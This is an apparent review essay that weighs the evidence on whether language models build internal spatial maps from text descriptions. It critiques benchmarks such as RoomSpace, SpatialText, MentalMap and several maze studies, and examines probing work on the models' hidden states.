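Even a perfect score on StepGame would be limited evidence that a model builds a map. Eleven objects form 55 pairs, and each question asks about only one pair. A model can answer by adding up the links between those two objects, without working out where the other objects are.

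### Rooms with more than one valid layout

In ordinary use, "A is east of B" means only that A is further east. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) built the RoomSpace benchmark around this looser meaning. It describes simulated square rooms containing furniture. Depending on the version, the descriptions specify which part of the room each object is in, whether it touches a wall, how pairs of objects lie relative to each other, and whether they are close together.

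RoomSpace counts an answer as correct if some placement of the objects on a grid satisfies both the answer and every stated relation, even if the answer doesn't match the simulated room. A program searches for such a placement by adding one object at a time and backtracking whenever the next object has nowhere to go. In the piano example, RoomSpace would accept both "left" and "right".

This is fairer than requiring one layout when the text allows several, but it can be very lenient. With the fan and the jar at unknown distances, all nine answers would pass. Models also get no credit for noticing that the text leaves the answer open, which human readers of indeterminate descriptions found difficult.

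Li and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 rooms, using only yes/no questions such as whether a fridge could be behind a shelving unit. GPT-4 did best. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose from three to seven, but generally improved when the text stated more relations. Extra relations lengthen the text but can shorten the chain of relations linking the two objects in the question. GPT-3.5 scored zero with six objects and five relations. Random answers would be right about half the time, so this score seems to reflect a habit of giving one answer and is little evidence of how well the model handles geometry. All three models are obsolete, and there seem to be no later published results.

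RoomSpace also has a version in which the reader stands at a door in the south wall and looks in. In one example, a fridge is in the north-east corner and a shelving unit in the south-west, and the correct answer is that the fridge is in front of the shelving unit and to its right. Many English speakers would say the fridge is behind the shelving unit, because it is further from the door. Accuracy barely changed when the story also used "front" and "behind" in RoomSpace's way, but it fell when the story used compass directions and only the question used terms like "front" and "behind".

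Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixture of views. The odd meaning of "front" would explain it equally well, since a model can work out the meaning from a story that uses the word, but not from one in compass terms. The drop can't show a failure of mental rotation, because the viewer faces north and right is therefore east.

### Compass directions and changed viewpoints

Models can answer some compass questions from memory, without working out a layout. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) therefore uses two sets of questions. The first, written with ChatGPT's help, relies largely on remembered facts. The second consists of short scenarios generated from templates, which vary how a person travels and whether the text says "I", "you" or "they". A sequel with the same title (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) extended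 the work to 28 models.

In such a scenario, someone might be on the east shore of a lake, and the model has to say which direction the lake is in. The answer is west whether the person is walking north or cycling south, so changes in a model's answer between versions of the question are more informative than its average score.

SpatialText, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, has more recent scores for compass relations and compares them with scores for other frames of reference. Besides its generated scenes, it has written descriptions of 100 photographs of bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and classrooms. The models see only the text. Some descriptions use compass directions, some give positions relative to an observer or an object, and some mix the two. The 485 questions range from repeating a stated fact to working out what someone would see from another position, planning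 a route or predicting the effect of moving something.

Most of the models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only large one. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. Guessing would score about 25%. The first three columns group the scores by the frame of the description, and the last two give scores for two kinds of question across all the descriptions.

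| Model | Compass | Observer or object | Mixed | Stated facts | Changed viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 59 | 76 | 91 | 86 |
| OpenPangu 7B | 81 | 52 | 64 | 91 | 66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 57 | 60 | 90 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 48 | 54 | 79 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 33 | 26 | 52 | 31 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models handle stated facts and fixed directions well but fail when the viewpoint has to turn. The first claim is right for most of the newer models, but the second is doubtful, because none of the 46 questions about egocentric descriptions involves a change of viewpoint, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86% on the questions that do. Of the 46 egocentric questions, 28 ask where things are in an unchanging room. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 12 of those correctly (43%), compared with 89% of the same type of question about compass descriptions. That gap is large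 even for so few questions, but it concerns reading a layout in egocentric terms rather than changing viewpoint.

The smaller models had more trouble with changed viewpoints, though less than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They write that the middle group fell below 40%, but their table shows those models scoring between 55% and 62%.

SpatialText also used different sets of questions for the two frames, 231 for compass descriptions and 46 for egocentric ones, which weakens the comparison between them. Taylor and Tversky's readers all judged the same statements, which makes a difference between frames much easier to interpret. Not every model has trouble with body-relative directions, since Gemini 3 Pro made no errors on walks that involved them.

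### Does a wrong "left" mean there is no map?

The argument that these errors show the models have no map relies heavily on one mistake. When the text describes someone lying on their back with their head to the north, the models often place the person's left side to the west, but it is to the east. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to word association, because "left" and "west" often go together, as they do on an ordinary map.

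A model could make the same mistake while reasoning about space. Someone who stands facing north does have west on their left. If the model takes "head to the north" to mean "facing north" and then turns correctly, it also arrives at west. Moving the head to the east would separate the two explanations:

| Head points | Correct direction of the left side | Answer if the head's direction is taken as the facing direction | Answer from pairing "left" with "west" |
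|---|---|---|---|
| north | east | west | west |
| east | south | north | west |

If models still answered "west" in the second case, word association would be the better explanation. If they answered "north", that would suggest they had the heading wrong, and researchers could check by probing how the models represented it. Neither mistake would show that the models had put the furniture in the wrong place.

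Jiang and colleagues also found that models tend to assume a bed faces north or lines up with a main wall, whatever the description says. This is better evidence that models rely on common associations, because the assumption overrides the text. But a model that makes this mistake could still have built a layout with the bed turned the wrong way. SpatialText scores each answer separately, so its results can't show whether a model's mistakes about the bed all fit the same wrong orientation. They do support the weaker conclusion that small models are unreliable at these questions.

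Jiang and colleagues make a second argument from the generated scenes, but the overall scores don't support it. They report that models do worse when the text fixes every relation than when it leaves some out, and infer that the models can't combine all the relations into one layout. In eight of the 14 comparisons, however, models scored higher with the complete descriptions. The comparisons cover seven models, each tested on flat and three-dimensional scenes.

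Models, especially weak ones, do score higher on incomplete scenes when the question asks for the relation between two objects. Qwen2.5 7B answered 1 of 100 such questions correctly on complete flat scenes and 19 of 100 on incomplete ones. In three dimensions, its score rose from 0 to 28. A model that answers "can't be determined" whenever it can't work out the relation will score higher on incomplete scenes without understanding them any better.

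### The same homes in eight languages

A model's map of a room should not depend on the language of the description. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models on descriptions of 100 simulated homes in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Thai. They also gave most of the models the same information as structured data, to distinguish difficulty with spatial reasoning from difficulty with understanding prose.

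The MentalMap benchmark has six levels. The first three cover stated facts, relations to one reference object, and relations among several objects. The fourth covers directions from different viewpoints, the fifth covers the effects of actions, and in the sixth the model writes out the scene as a graph. At least three native speakers of each language tried a sample of the viewpoint and action questions without making notes. These are some of the English scores, as percentages. Scores in the graph column include partial credit.

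| | Stated facts | Viewpoint | Effects of actions | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 | 26 | 57 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87 | 15 | 56 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 29 | 71 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 32 | 52 | 93 |
| People | not tested | 0 | 42 | not tested |

The high graph scores are weak evidence of a map, because the graph records only which object is in or on which other object. A model could get it entirely right without representing which side of the room anything is on.

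The viewpoint scores are the main result. Pan and colleagues report that, in every language, models with reasonable scores on stated facts scored less than half as high on viewpoint questions. Their detailed results contain a few exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, which scored 41% on stated facts and 29% on viewpoint questions, but the drop is large almost everywhere. Asking for written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 16 points.

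People scored zero on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues blame the limits of working memory when a reader has only text. Memory may well have mattered, since the sample favoured hard items and skipped questions counted as wrong. But some questions were yes/no, and anyone guessing at those should have got some right. The zeros therefore suggest that people skipped the questions, misunderstood them, or gave answers that the scoring didn't accept. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the case against the language models. People can form spatial models from text, so if they score zero on a test, a low score on it can't show that a system has no map.

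Some scores on the yes/no viewpoint question are just as strange. SmolLM2, the smallest model, got 100% in Arabic and Thai and close to 0% in the other six languages. Qwen2.5 7B got 90% in English and at most 17% in any other language. These scores probably reflect a bias toward "yes" or "no" that changes with the language of the prompt.

That makes differences between languages hard to interpret, but much of the gap between Arabic and the three European languages seems to arise in reading the description or expressing the answer. Across nine models, average scores on stated facts were 50% for the European languages and 29% for Arabic, and on viewpoint questions they were 15% and 11%. The models already did much worse in Arabic when they only had to repeat what the text said, and the gap did not widen when they had to change viewpoint. A model could represent rooms the same way in every language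 and still produce this pattern, because it can't place an object correctly if it has misread the sentence.

The use of English prose can't explain the low viewpoint scores. When structured data replaced the prose, GPT-4o's score on the effects of actions rose from 52% to 62%, but its viewpoint score rose only from 32% to 34%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also improved on actions but got slightly worse on viewpoints.

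If a model made the same mistakes in different languages, that would be much better evidence of a shared map than similar average scores. MentalMap describes the same homes in every language, so researchers could check whether a model that puts a lamp on the wrong side of a sofa in Spanish also does so in Thai.

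## Why can a model answer correctly without a map?

In the example layout, a walker goes from the apple to the bell, cup, drum and egg. Suppose a model is asked what is one step south of the egg. It could answer with the first object in the text, or the most recent one. It could add up the moves when the question arrives, get (1, 0), and search the text for an object at that position. Or it could have placed all five objects on a map while processing the description, then look up (1, 0) on that stored map.

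| Strategy | South of the egg? | North of the bell? | West of the cup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first object | apple | apple | apple |
| Name the latest object | egg | egg | egg |
| Add up coordinates when asked | bell | egg | bell |
| Consult a stored map | bell | egg | bell |

The description never states that the egg is north of the bell, but a model that always names the latest object would still happen to answer the second question correctly. Only its answers to the other questions reveal this shortcut. Adding up coordinates and consulting a map, if done without mistakes, both give the right answer to everything the description settles, so even a benchmark with a million questions couldn't distinguish them by score.

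Correct answers can rule out a shortcut only if the benchmark includes a question on which that shortcut fails. They can't show whether the model worked out the positions before it needed them. A model could add up the moves only when asked where an object is, then start from scratch for the next question.

A model can also change strategy. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), a model trained on random walks switched from local shortcuts to map-based answers when it had more information about the layout. A model can answer the usual questions well even when its map is bad, as one trained on New York taxi routes did.

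Mistakes and inconsistencies are more informative than correct answers. If a model uses a map and gets its position slightly wrong, it should name something near the right place. Its answers should depend on the layout, not on how the text describes it. Once it has computed where things are, it should be able to reuse the result.

### Where GPT-4's wrong answers fell

Yamada and colleagues looked for near misses in GPT-4's answers about described walks. When GPT-4 was wrong, it almost always named another object from the prompt, so they could measure how far off it was. They used two measures. Spatial distance is the smallest number of steps on the layout between the correct object and the one GPT-4 named. Temporal distance is how far apart the two objects are in the text, so neighbours in the text are at distance 1. If the bell is the correct answer in the example, the distances are:

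| Wrong answer | Spatial distance | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 1 |
| cup | 1 | 1 |
| drum | 2 | 2 |
| egg | 1 | 3 |

The egg is the only object that is close to the bell on the map but not in the text. The cup is close to the bell in both, because two objects that follow each other in a walk are always one step apart. A model that wrongly answers "cup" could therefore be confusing either nearby locations or neighbouring words.

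For each kind of grid, Yamada and colleagues collected 1,000 answers, kept the wrong ones, and compared their distances from the correct object with those of objects picked at random from the path. On square grids, GPT-4 chose objects one step away on the grid more often than expected, and also objects one step away in the text. Among the errors one step away on the grid, it favoured objects that were close in the text. Yamada and colleagues conclude that both kinds of closeness influenced the errors. But the excess of errors one step away in the text would by itself produce an excess one step away on the grid, so the evidence for a spatial effect is weak.

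In these near misses, GPT-4 named places next to the correct one, which the walker could not have reached in eight moves. Each move on a square grid switches colour, as on a chessboard, and neighbouring places have opposite colours. A solver who loses count of one move would make exactly this mistake, so the near misses fit a faulty running total at least as well as a blurred map.

On hexagonal grids, the errors peaked at a distance of 2 on both measures because GPT-4 tended to name the first object on the path, which is two places before the usual answer. Here we can identify the strategy, the crudest in the table, from the mistakes.

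On triangular grids, the spatial distances of GPT-4's errors looked almost the same as those from random guessing, while the temporal distances had a spike at 1. In 41.6% of the errors in that spike, GPT-4 had named the starting object. Every error at a temporal distance of 1 is also at a spatial distance of 1. So if errors at a temporal distance of 1 were more common than chance and errors at a spatial distance of 1 were not, GPT-4 must have named objects that were close only on the map less often than chance, which is further evidence against the map hypothesis. Yamada and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to construct the triangular grid accurately.

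Their better evidence for spatial structure comes from prompts that list the whole map, row by row, before giving any moves:

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

Distance in the text therefore differs from distance on the map. C and D are neighbours in the text but three steps apart on the map, while A and D are three places apart in the text but one step apart on the map. GPT-4's errors peaked at text distances of 3 and 6, which are the distances to objects one and two rows away in the same column. If the model merely confused objects that were close together in the list, errors should have become steadily rarer as text distance grew. Errors were also spread almost identically across rows and columns. Yamada and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 models some of the two-dimensional structure.

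The peaks rule out simple confusion between neighbours in the list, but they don't require a two-dimensional map. A model could keep the nine objects as a flat list and treat "right" as one place forward and "down" as three places forward. Missing one "down" would then put the answer off by three places, and missing two would put it off by six.

A coarse internal map would also produce near misses, and there is some direct evidence that models can have one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes of a model's activity in grid worlds located the agent and its goal to within two steps, even on 15 by 15 grids. But we can't tell from errors in the answers whether they come from such a map or from poor counting.

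### The same layout in other words

Rewording a question or reversing it is a simple test of whether a model's answers depend on the layout. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* turns this test into a two-part score. The first part is the share of answers that agree across three wordings. The second is 1 if the model gives the correct inverse when the question is reversed, 0.5 if partly right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model places the egg north of the bell in two wordings and north-east in the third, then correctly places the bell south of the egg. It scores 2/3 and 1, for an average of 0.83.

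A model can score 1 even if all its answers are wrong, as long as they are consistent. It can also score 1 without a stored map, because reversing a question only changes the signs of the coordinates it has to add.

Changing how the layout is described is a harder test. Yamada and colleagues described the same kind of 3 by 3 grid to GPT-4 in four ways. In row order, the example layout would begin "in the bottom row, from left to right, are an apple, a bell and a cup". In random order, the description gives each object's grid position, but lists the objects in no spatial sequence. In snake order, the description follows one row, then the next in the opposite direction, like the walk in the example. The fourth version uses snake order and adds coordinates after each step.

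| Description | GPT-4's accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 0.572 | 0.019 |
| Random order, with positions | 0.495 | 0.007 |
| Snake order | 0.440 | 0.057 |
| Snake order, with coordinates | 0.525 | 0.049 |

Yamada and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 stores something like a dictionary, which lets it look up objects by row number or position. The first two versions give these entries directly, but in snake order the model has to work out each position. Adding coordinates to the snake-order version removes that step, and accuracy rose as they expected. The advantage of random over snake order is less certain, because it is about as large as the variation between runs of the snake-order version.

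The dictionary is a plausible explanation, but it works equally well if GPT-4 looks up each object in the text only when it needs it. Coordinates make a map easier to build but also less necessary.

GPT-4 also did worse when it received the whole map first than when it learned the objects one step at a time. This held for squares and rings, both with eight moves. The drop may just mean that the whole-map task is harder, since the two tasks differ in more than wording. In the stepwise version, the walker reaches a new place on every move except the last, and the text names each object on the way. In the whole-map version, the walker can go back and forth, and nothing along the way confirms the position.

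### Coordinates, pictures made of text, and prose

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) compared prompt formats on a simpler task. A model has ten moves, chosen one at a time, to steer an agent to a goal on an empty 5 by 5 grid. Before each move, the prompt gives the current positions in one of six formats. Two are Cartesian, with coordinates written as labelled data or as chess squares. Two are drawings of the grid made from symbols or words, and two describe its rows or columns in prose.

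Martorell tested six Llama 3 models, with 1 to 90 billion parameters, 100 times in each format. The Cartesian formats worked best. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with labelled coordinates but 30% with the best of the other formats. The largest model succeeded in 98% of trials with labelled coordinates, and the two largest scored above 74% in every format. The smallest two mostly did no better than an agent moving at random, which succeeded about 10% of the time.

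With coordinates, the task hardly requires a layout. If the agent is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (4, 3), the model only has to compare 1 with 4 to choose a move to the right. Even the 98% is therefore weak evidence of a map.

Martorell also trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probes could recover the positions of the agent and the goal on new examples in the format used to train them, but they transferred poorly to other formats. The model might represent the grid differently in each format. However, each probe had 4,096 inputs and at most about 450 training examples, which it fitted perfectly, so it could easily have learned peculiarities of one format and missed something that all six share.

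Martorell therefore looked at the individual numbers in the hidden states, called units. A rat's brain has place cells, which become active when the animal is in a particular place. No unit in the model tracked the same grid square in all six formats, but many tracked broader features:

| Feature | Units that tracked it in all six formats |
|---|---|
| Agent's horizontal position | 448 |
| Agent's vertical position | 258 |
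| Whether the agent is at the border | 373 |
| Whether the chosen move is correct | 286 |

These numbers are small for a model with about 131,000 such units, but they are well above chance. For correct moves, a shuffled comparison had only 12 shared units. The shared units show that the model represents some spatial information in a similar way however the prompt presents it.

The model didn't seem to need the units that tracked correct moves or position. When Martorell silenced 286 units that tracked correct moves, success went from 59% to 55%, which is within the noise for 100 trials. After silencing the units that tracked position, it was 62%. But both tests used labelled coordinates, where comparing two numbers is enough to choose a correct move. Silencing the same units while the model worked from prose or a drawing would have been a better test of whether it uses them as a map. Martorell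 also silenced every unit that tracked correct moves with labelled coordinates, about 60% of the total. The model then stopped producing coherent moves, so this result is weak evidence about how it handles space.

### Lists of links and duplicate names

In *The Sword, Shield, and Achilles’ Heel*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same facts about simulated buildings as continuous prose, as nested lists of regions, rooms and objects, or in clusters of related places. The models had to locate objects, judge directions, say whether rooms were connected or reachable, and plan routes. The models ranged from versions of Qwen3 and Llama with 4 billion parameters or fewer to ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5.

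In simple buildings, the small models did better with nested lists, while the largest did better with prose. Models of every size did worst with clusters. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rooms from 6 to 14, the small models' advantage with nested lists disappeared at around ten rooms, and beyond that they did better with prose. Larger models had nearly the same average accuracy with both formats. Shortening the descriptions lowered accuracy only moderately in buildings with up to eight rooms. In larger buildings, accuracy collapsed when the text was cut to less than half its original length, even though the shorter versions were supposed to keep all the spatial facts.

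A model that understood every description equally well and turned them all into the same map would not show these differences. The effect of size suggests that small models don't understand them all equally well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how models distribute attention over the text, but they measured only the models' answers.

They also compared descriptions that list which rooms are connected with descriptions that give only coordinates. Accuracy was 22 to 32 percentage points higher with the list of connections, for small, medium and large models. Martorell found coordinates best, but in an empty grid, where the next move is almost obvious from the coordinates. In a building, two rooms can be close together with a wall between them, so a model with only coordinates has to guess which rooms are connected. In both studies, models did best with the format that left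 them the least to work out. One would expect this of a model that calculates answers from the text, although a model that builds a map would benefit too.

When Zhang and colleagues gave two rooms the same label, such as "Bedroom", models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost more than 21 percentage points on average, even though each room kept a unique identifier and the connections were still correct. A map should distinguish two bedrooms by their locations, but these models evidently relied on the names, even when the rest of the description was enough to tell the rooms apart.

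### Mazes as lists and as drawings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the widest gap between formats in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. The start and goal were in opposite corners, and the model had to write out the shortest path. One format was an adjacency list, which gives every pair of connected cells, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other was a character drawing, with "#" for a wall and "." for an open cell.

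The table gives the percentage of mazes solved when the prompt told the model to reason in writing first:

| Model | 5 by 5, list | 5 by 5, drawing | 7 by 7, list | 7 by 7, drawing | 9 by 9, list | 9 by 9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

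Three of the models did far better with lists. Li and colleagues infer that the models use methods tied to a particular format and have no abstract grasp of the maze.

But the advantage of lists depends on written reasoning. Without instructions to reason, Gemini solved 8% of the 5 by 5 mazes from lists and 34% from drawings. With reasoning, it still solved 34% from drawings. A model that reasons in writing can search a list step by step, finding the current cell, copying out its neighbours and repeating, without a map of the whole maze. When models didn't reason first, they typically headed straight for the goal and ignored the walls.

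When mazes were given as drawings, four models each solved about 30% of the small ones and 10% to 14% of the large ones, which suggests a common obstacle. One possible obstacle is numbering the cells. A model can copy coordinates from a list in the prompt, but it has to number the cells in a drawing itself. Li and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the reference path, so a model that found the way through but wrote the row before the column would usually fail.

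Exact matching can also mark a good route wrong, because these mazes contain loops and can have more than one good route. This can't explain the gap between formats, since the mazes were the same in both, but it may have contributed to GPT-5-mini's poor results. The model scored at least 96% on every question that asked it to compare path lengths in 5 by 5 mazes given as lists, which is hard to do without finding the paths.

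Li and colleagues also trained T5, an older and much smaller kind of model, on 8,000 mazes of a single size. After training on 5 by 5 mazes, it solved 81% of new 5 by 5 mazes but only 9% of 9 by 9 mazes. After training on 9 by 9 mazes, it solved 78% of 5 by 5 mazes. The model had learned a procedure that worked on mazes up to the size it was trained on, not a general way of finding routes.

### Asking the same question twice

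To see whether models reuse what they have worked out, Li and colleagues put four true-or-false questions about a maze into one prompt. Each asked whether one cell was closer to a second cell than to a third, measured along the paths. The fourth question was identical to the first. These are the percentages of correct answers to the question when it first appeared and when it came back:

| Model | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 |
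|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94, then 98 | 78, then 92 | 70, then 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100, then 100 | 92, then 90 | 70, then 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50, then 50 | 32, then 32 | 50, then 50 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50, then 84 | 68, then 74 | 48, then 70 |

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the first explanation's wording reappeared in the fourth. Gemini and GPT-5-mini repeated most of it on small mazes, and Gemini often wrote out the entire search again. Claude and DeepSeek gave much shorter explanations the second time, and Claude sometimes introduced them with "From my previous analysis".

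The paper concludes overall that models treat each question independently, and *SpatialBench*, the project's evaluation platform, lists the result as "No spatial memory". This doesn't fit Claude, which had the same accuracy both times in every size of maze and explicitly referred to its earlier work. However, its answers were no more accurate than guessing, so the earlier results it reused were of no use.

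DeepSeek is the opposite case. Its short explanations look like reuse, but its accuracy on the 5 by 5 mazes rose from 50% to 84%, so it must have changed its answer to the identical question in at least a third of the mazes. An AI judge couldn't tell these cases apart. It gave all four models high scores for reuse, from 82 to 97 out of 100.

Even a cleaner result would be little evidence of whether a model builds a map, because the first answer is still in the text when the question is repeated, and the model can copy it without any idea of the layout. But a person with a map on the table might well measure the distances again.

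A second test avoids simple copying. It uses the corners of the maze, A and B at the top and C and D at the bottom, and its centre, M:

| Question | Distances to compare |
|---|---|
| first | A to M, and A to B |
| second | D to M, and D to C |
| third | B to C, and B to M |

Li and colleagues expected a model that combined its earlier results to do better on the third question. On that question, Gemini scored 2.6 percentage points above its average for the first two and Claude scored 1.6 points above, while GPT-5-mini scored 2.2 points below and DeepSeek scored 2.4 points below. With 250 mazes per model, differences this small could easily be chance. The design is also flawed, because neither distance in the third question appears in the first two. The earlier searches might find a useful stretch of path near the centre, but a model with a perfect map could answer all three questions without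 benefiting from their order.

GPT-5-mini's scores on this test fell from nearly 100% on the smallest mazes to 4% on the largest. Guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right, so most of its answers on the largest mazes were probably missing or unreadable.

Other maze studies tested consistency while the model was finding a route. Jiang, Luo and Meng compared models' choices at junctions when each was a separate question and when it was part of a full path. In 7 by 7 mazes, models chose the right branch 52% of the time when asked separately and 43% of the time along a path. In 30 by 30 mazes, the figures were 40% and 12%. Jiang, Luo and Meng argue that accumulating errors can't explain the gap, because if they did, each choice should be as reliable on the path as it is alone.

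A model with a stable map should choose the same branch at a junction whether it reaches the junction along a path or is asked about it in a separate question. But some junctions along the path aren't comparable with those in the separate questions. After one wrong turn, a model can pass several more junctions from which the only way to the goal is back. These models almost never turned back, so a single mistake could be counted many times.

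*MazeEval* (2025) reports a related failure in models that explored mazes step by step. In every failed run, the model visited the same cell at least ten times, even though it had a full record of its path. This is better evidence of poor use of spatial information than a repeated calculation is, because going in circles defeats the purpose of the task. But the models may still have had a map and failed to plan with it.

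### Trouble reading or no map?

The main behavioural argument against maps is that models' performance is sensitive to format. But a model may be able to build and use a map and still have trouble getting the facts out of certain kinds of text. Most people would find a maze much easier to solve as a drawing than as a list of forty pairs of coordinates, which doesn't mean they have no sense of space. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may encode the structure of a maze and fail to use it under some prompts.

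Drawings made of characters are awkward for a language model because it receives text as one long sequence, where the cell to the right comes next but the cell below comes a whole row later. Martorell's results fit the idea that reading these drawings is a skill that improves with model size, since the largest models did well in every format. Unfamiliar notation is probably not the problem, because Gemini still solved only 34% of the small drawn mazes after seeing five solved examples.

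The reply needs a separate test, in which models answer simple questions about the text before they have to find a route. Jiang, Luo and Meng included one for mazes given as lists of open cells. When asked to list the open cells in a given row, the models got 92% to 100% right at every maze size, so they could evidently read the list. But when asked which directions were open from a given cell, they scored only 32% to 56%, where guessing would get 25%. That question takes only four checks against the same list, so the models had trouble combining even a few facts they could retrieve.

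That counts against reading trouble as the explanation for failures on lists of coordinates, at least with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The question remains open for drawings, where the gap is widest, because Li and colleagues did not check whether their models could identify what was in a particular cell. Reading trouble also can't explain every failure. When Pan and colleagues replaced prose with structured data, GPT-4o's score on viewpoint questions barely changed.

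*Theory of Space* (2026) tested models that had to explore their surroundings. When the models received the correct map before the questions, they answered about 95% correctly. They could use a map once it was in the prompt, so their failures without it came from gathering the facts or assembling them. The same approach would work for drawn mazes if the model converted each drawing into an adjacency list before solving it. Errors in the list would suggest that the model had trouble reading the drawing. If both the list and the route were correct, that would show that the model could extract the structure but needed it in another form to solve the maze.

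## Can a stated layout be read from a model's hidden states, and does the model use it?

A wrong answer can come from misreading the text, from poor counting or from having no map, and the answer alone often doesn't show which. Researchers have trained probes to look for layouts in hidden states. The probes usually find some layout information, but in most of these studies they could have picked it up from the words of the description. Edits to hidden states have changed models' answers, but they may have changed only the model's choice of word, not where it represents any object.

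### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers normally fit a linear probe to many examples at once. With the hidden states as the rows of a matrix A and the correct values as the rows of a matrix Y, they look for the weights W that minimise the squared error:

‖Y − AW‖²

A probe that chooses between categories, such as "above" and "left", computes a score w · h + b for each category from the hidden state h and picks the category with the highest score.

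A probe may do well because the hidden states contain the answer or because the probe learned the task during fitting. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the matching control task, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

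selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any set of labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

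*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solver of a control task only memorises, and assigns the most frequent label to any word not in its training data. A control task can therefore detect memorisation, but not other ways a probe could score well without reading the information from the hidden states.

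For described layouts, the obvious control would give each object a fixed random position, so that "bell" is always at (2, 3). If the probe does badly on this control, it isn't just memorising names, but it may still rely on other clues in the description, especially relation words such as "left". To rule those out, researchers also need to test a probe on the text alone.

### Two objects and a stated relation

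In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B short statements such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 object nouns and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They trained a linear probe to predict the relation from the hidden state at the last word, then tested it on objects left out of its training. Its accuracy rounded to 100% in all three layers they examined.

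But each sentence states its relation, so a program that searched for the word "above" would do just as well. The result therefore doesn't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned world model. Tehenan and colleagues report no control task, and one that gave random labels to objects wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the clue is the relation word.

Their next test asked whether relations combine as directions in space do. They averaged the hidden states for each relation, added the averages for "above" and "left", and compared the sum with the average for "above and left". The measure was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

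cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Over the four diagonal relations, the mean cosine in layer 24 was 0.40, or an angle of about 67 degrees. After Tehenan and colleagues projected the vectors onto the few directions along which the relations varied most, the mean cosine rose to 0.99 and the angle fell to 6 degrees.

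Projection can raise the cosine this way by discarding the parts of the vectors that disagree. For example, (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 2/6, or 0.33, but if we keep only the first two numbers of each, the vectors are identical and their cosine is 1. Similarly, the cosine of 0.99 after projection shows that the sum works within a small part of the hidden state, and the 0.40 before projection reflects how much lies outside that part.

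Tehenan and colleagues also report that three directions account for nearly all the variation among the probe's relation vectors, and take this as a sign of a compact spatial map. But the method they describe for their smaller models uses only four relation vectors and subtracts their average. Any four points fit in a three-dimensional space, so three directions always account for all the variation in that case.

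Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine of 0.40 needs an explanation. A simple explanation is that "above and left" contains both "above" and "left". If the hidden state only recorded which relation words the model had just read, the vector for the combined phrase would resemble the sum of the vectors for the two words. The vector for "red and round" might resemble the sum of the vectors for "red" and "round" for the same reason, which would not show that the model had built a map.

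Tehenan and colleagues tested whether hidden states encode objects' locations by projecting the objects' hidden states onto a plane and clustering them. The clusters had a purity of 77.5%, meaning that 77.5% of the states fell in a cluster where their own relation was the most common. With four equally common relations, purity can't fall below 25%. However, a model like Llama reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "cup" in "The cup is above the table" can't reflect a relation the model hasn't read yet. The clusters must come from later tokens, and they may only reflect which relation word each sentence contains.

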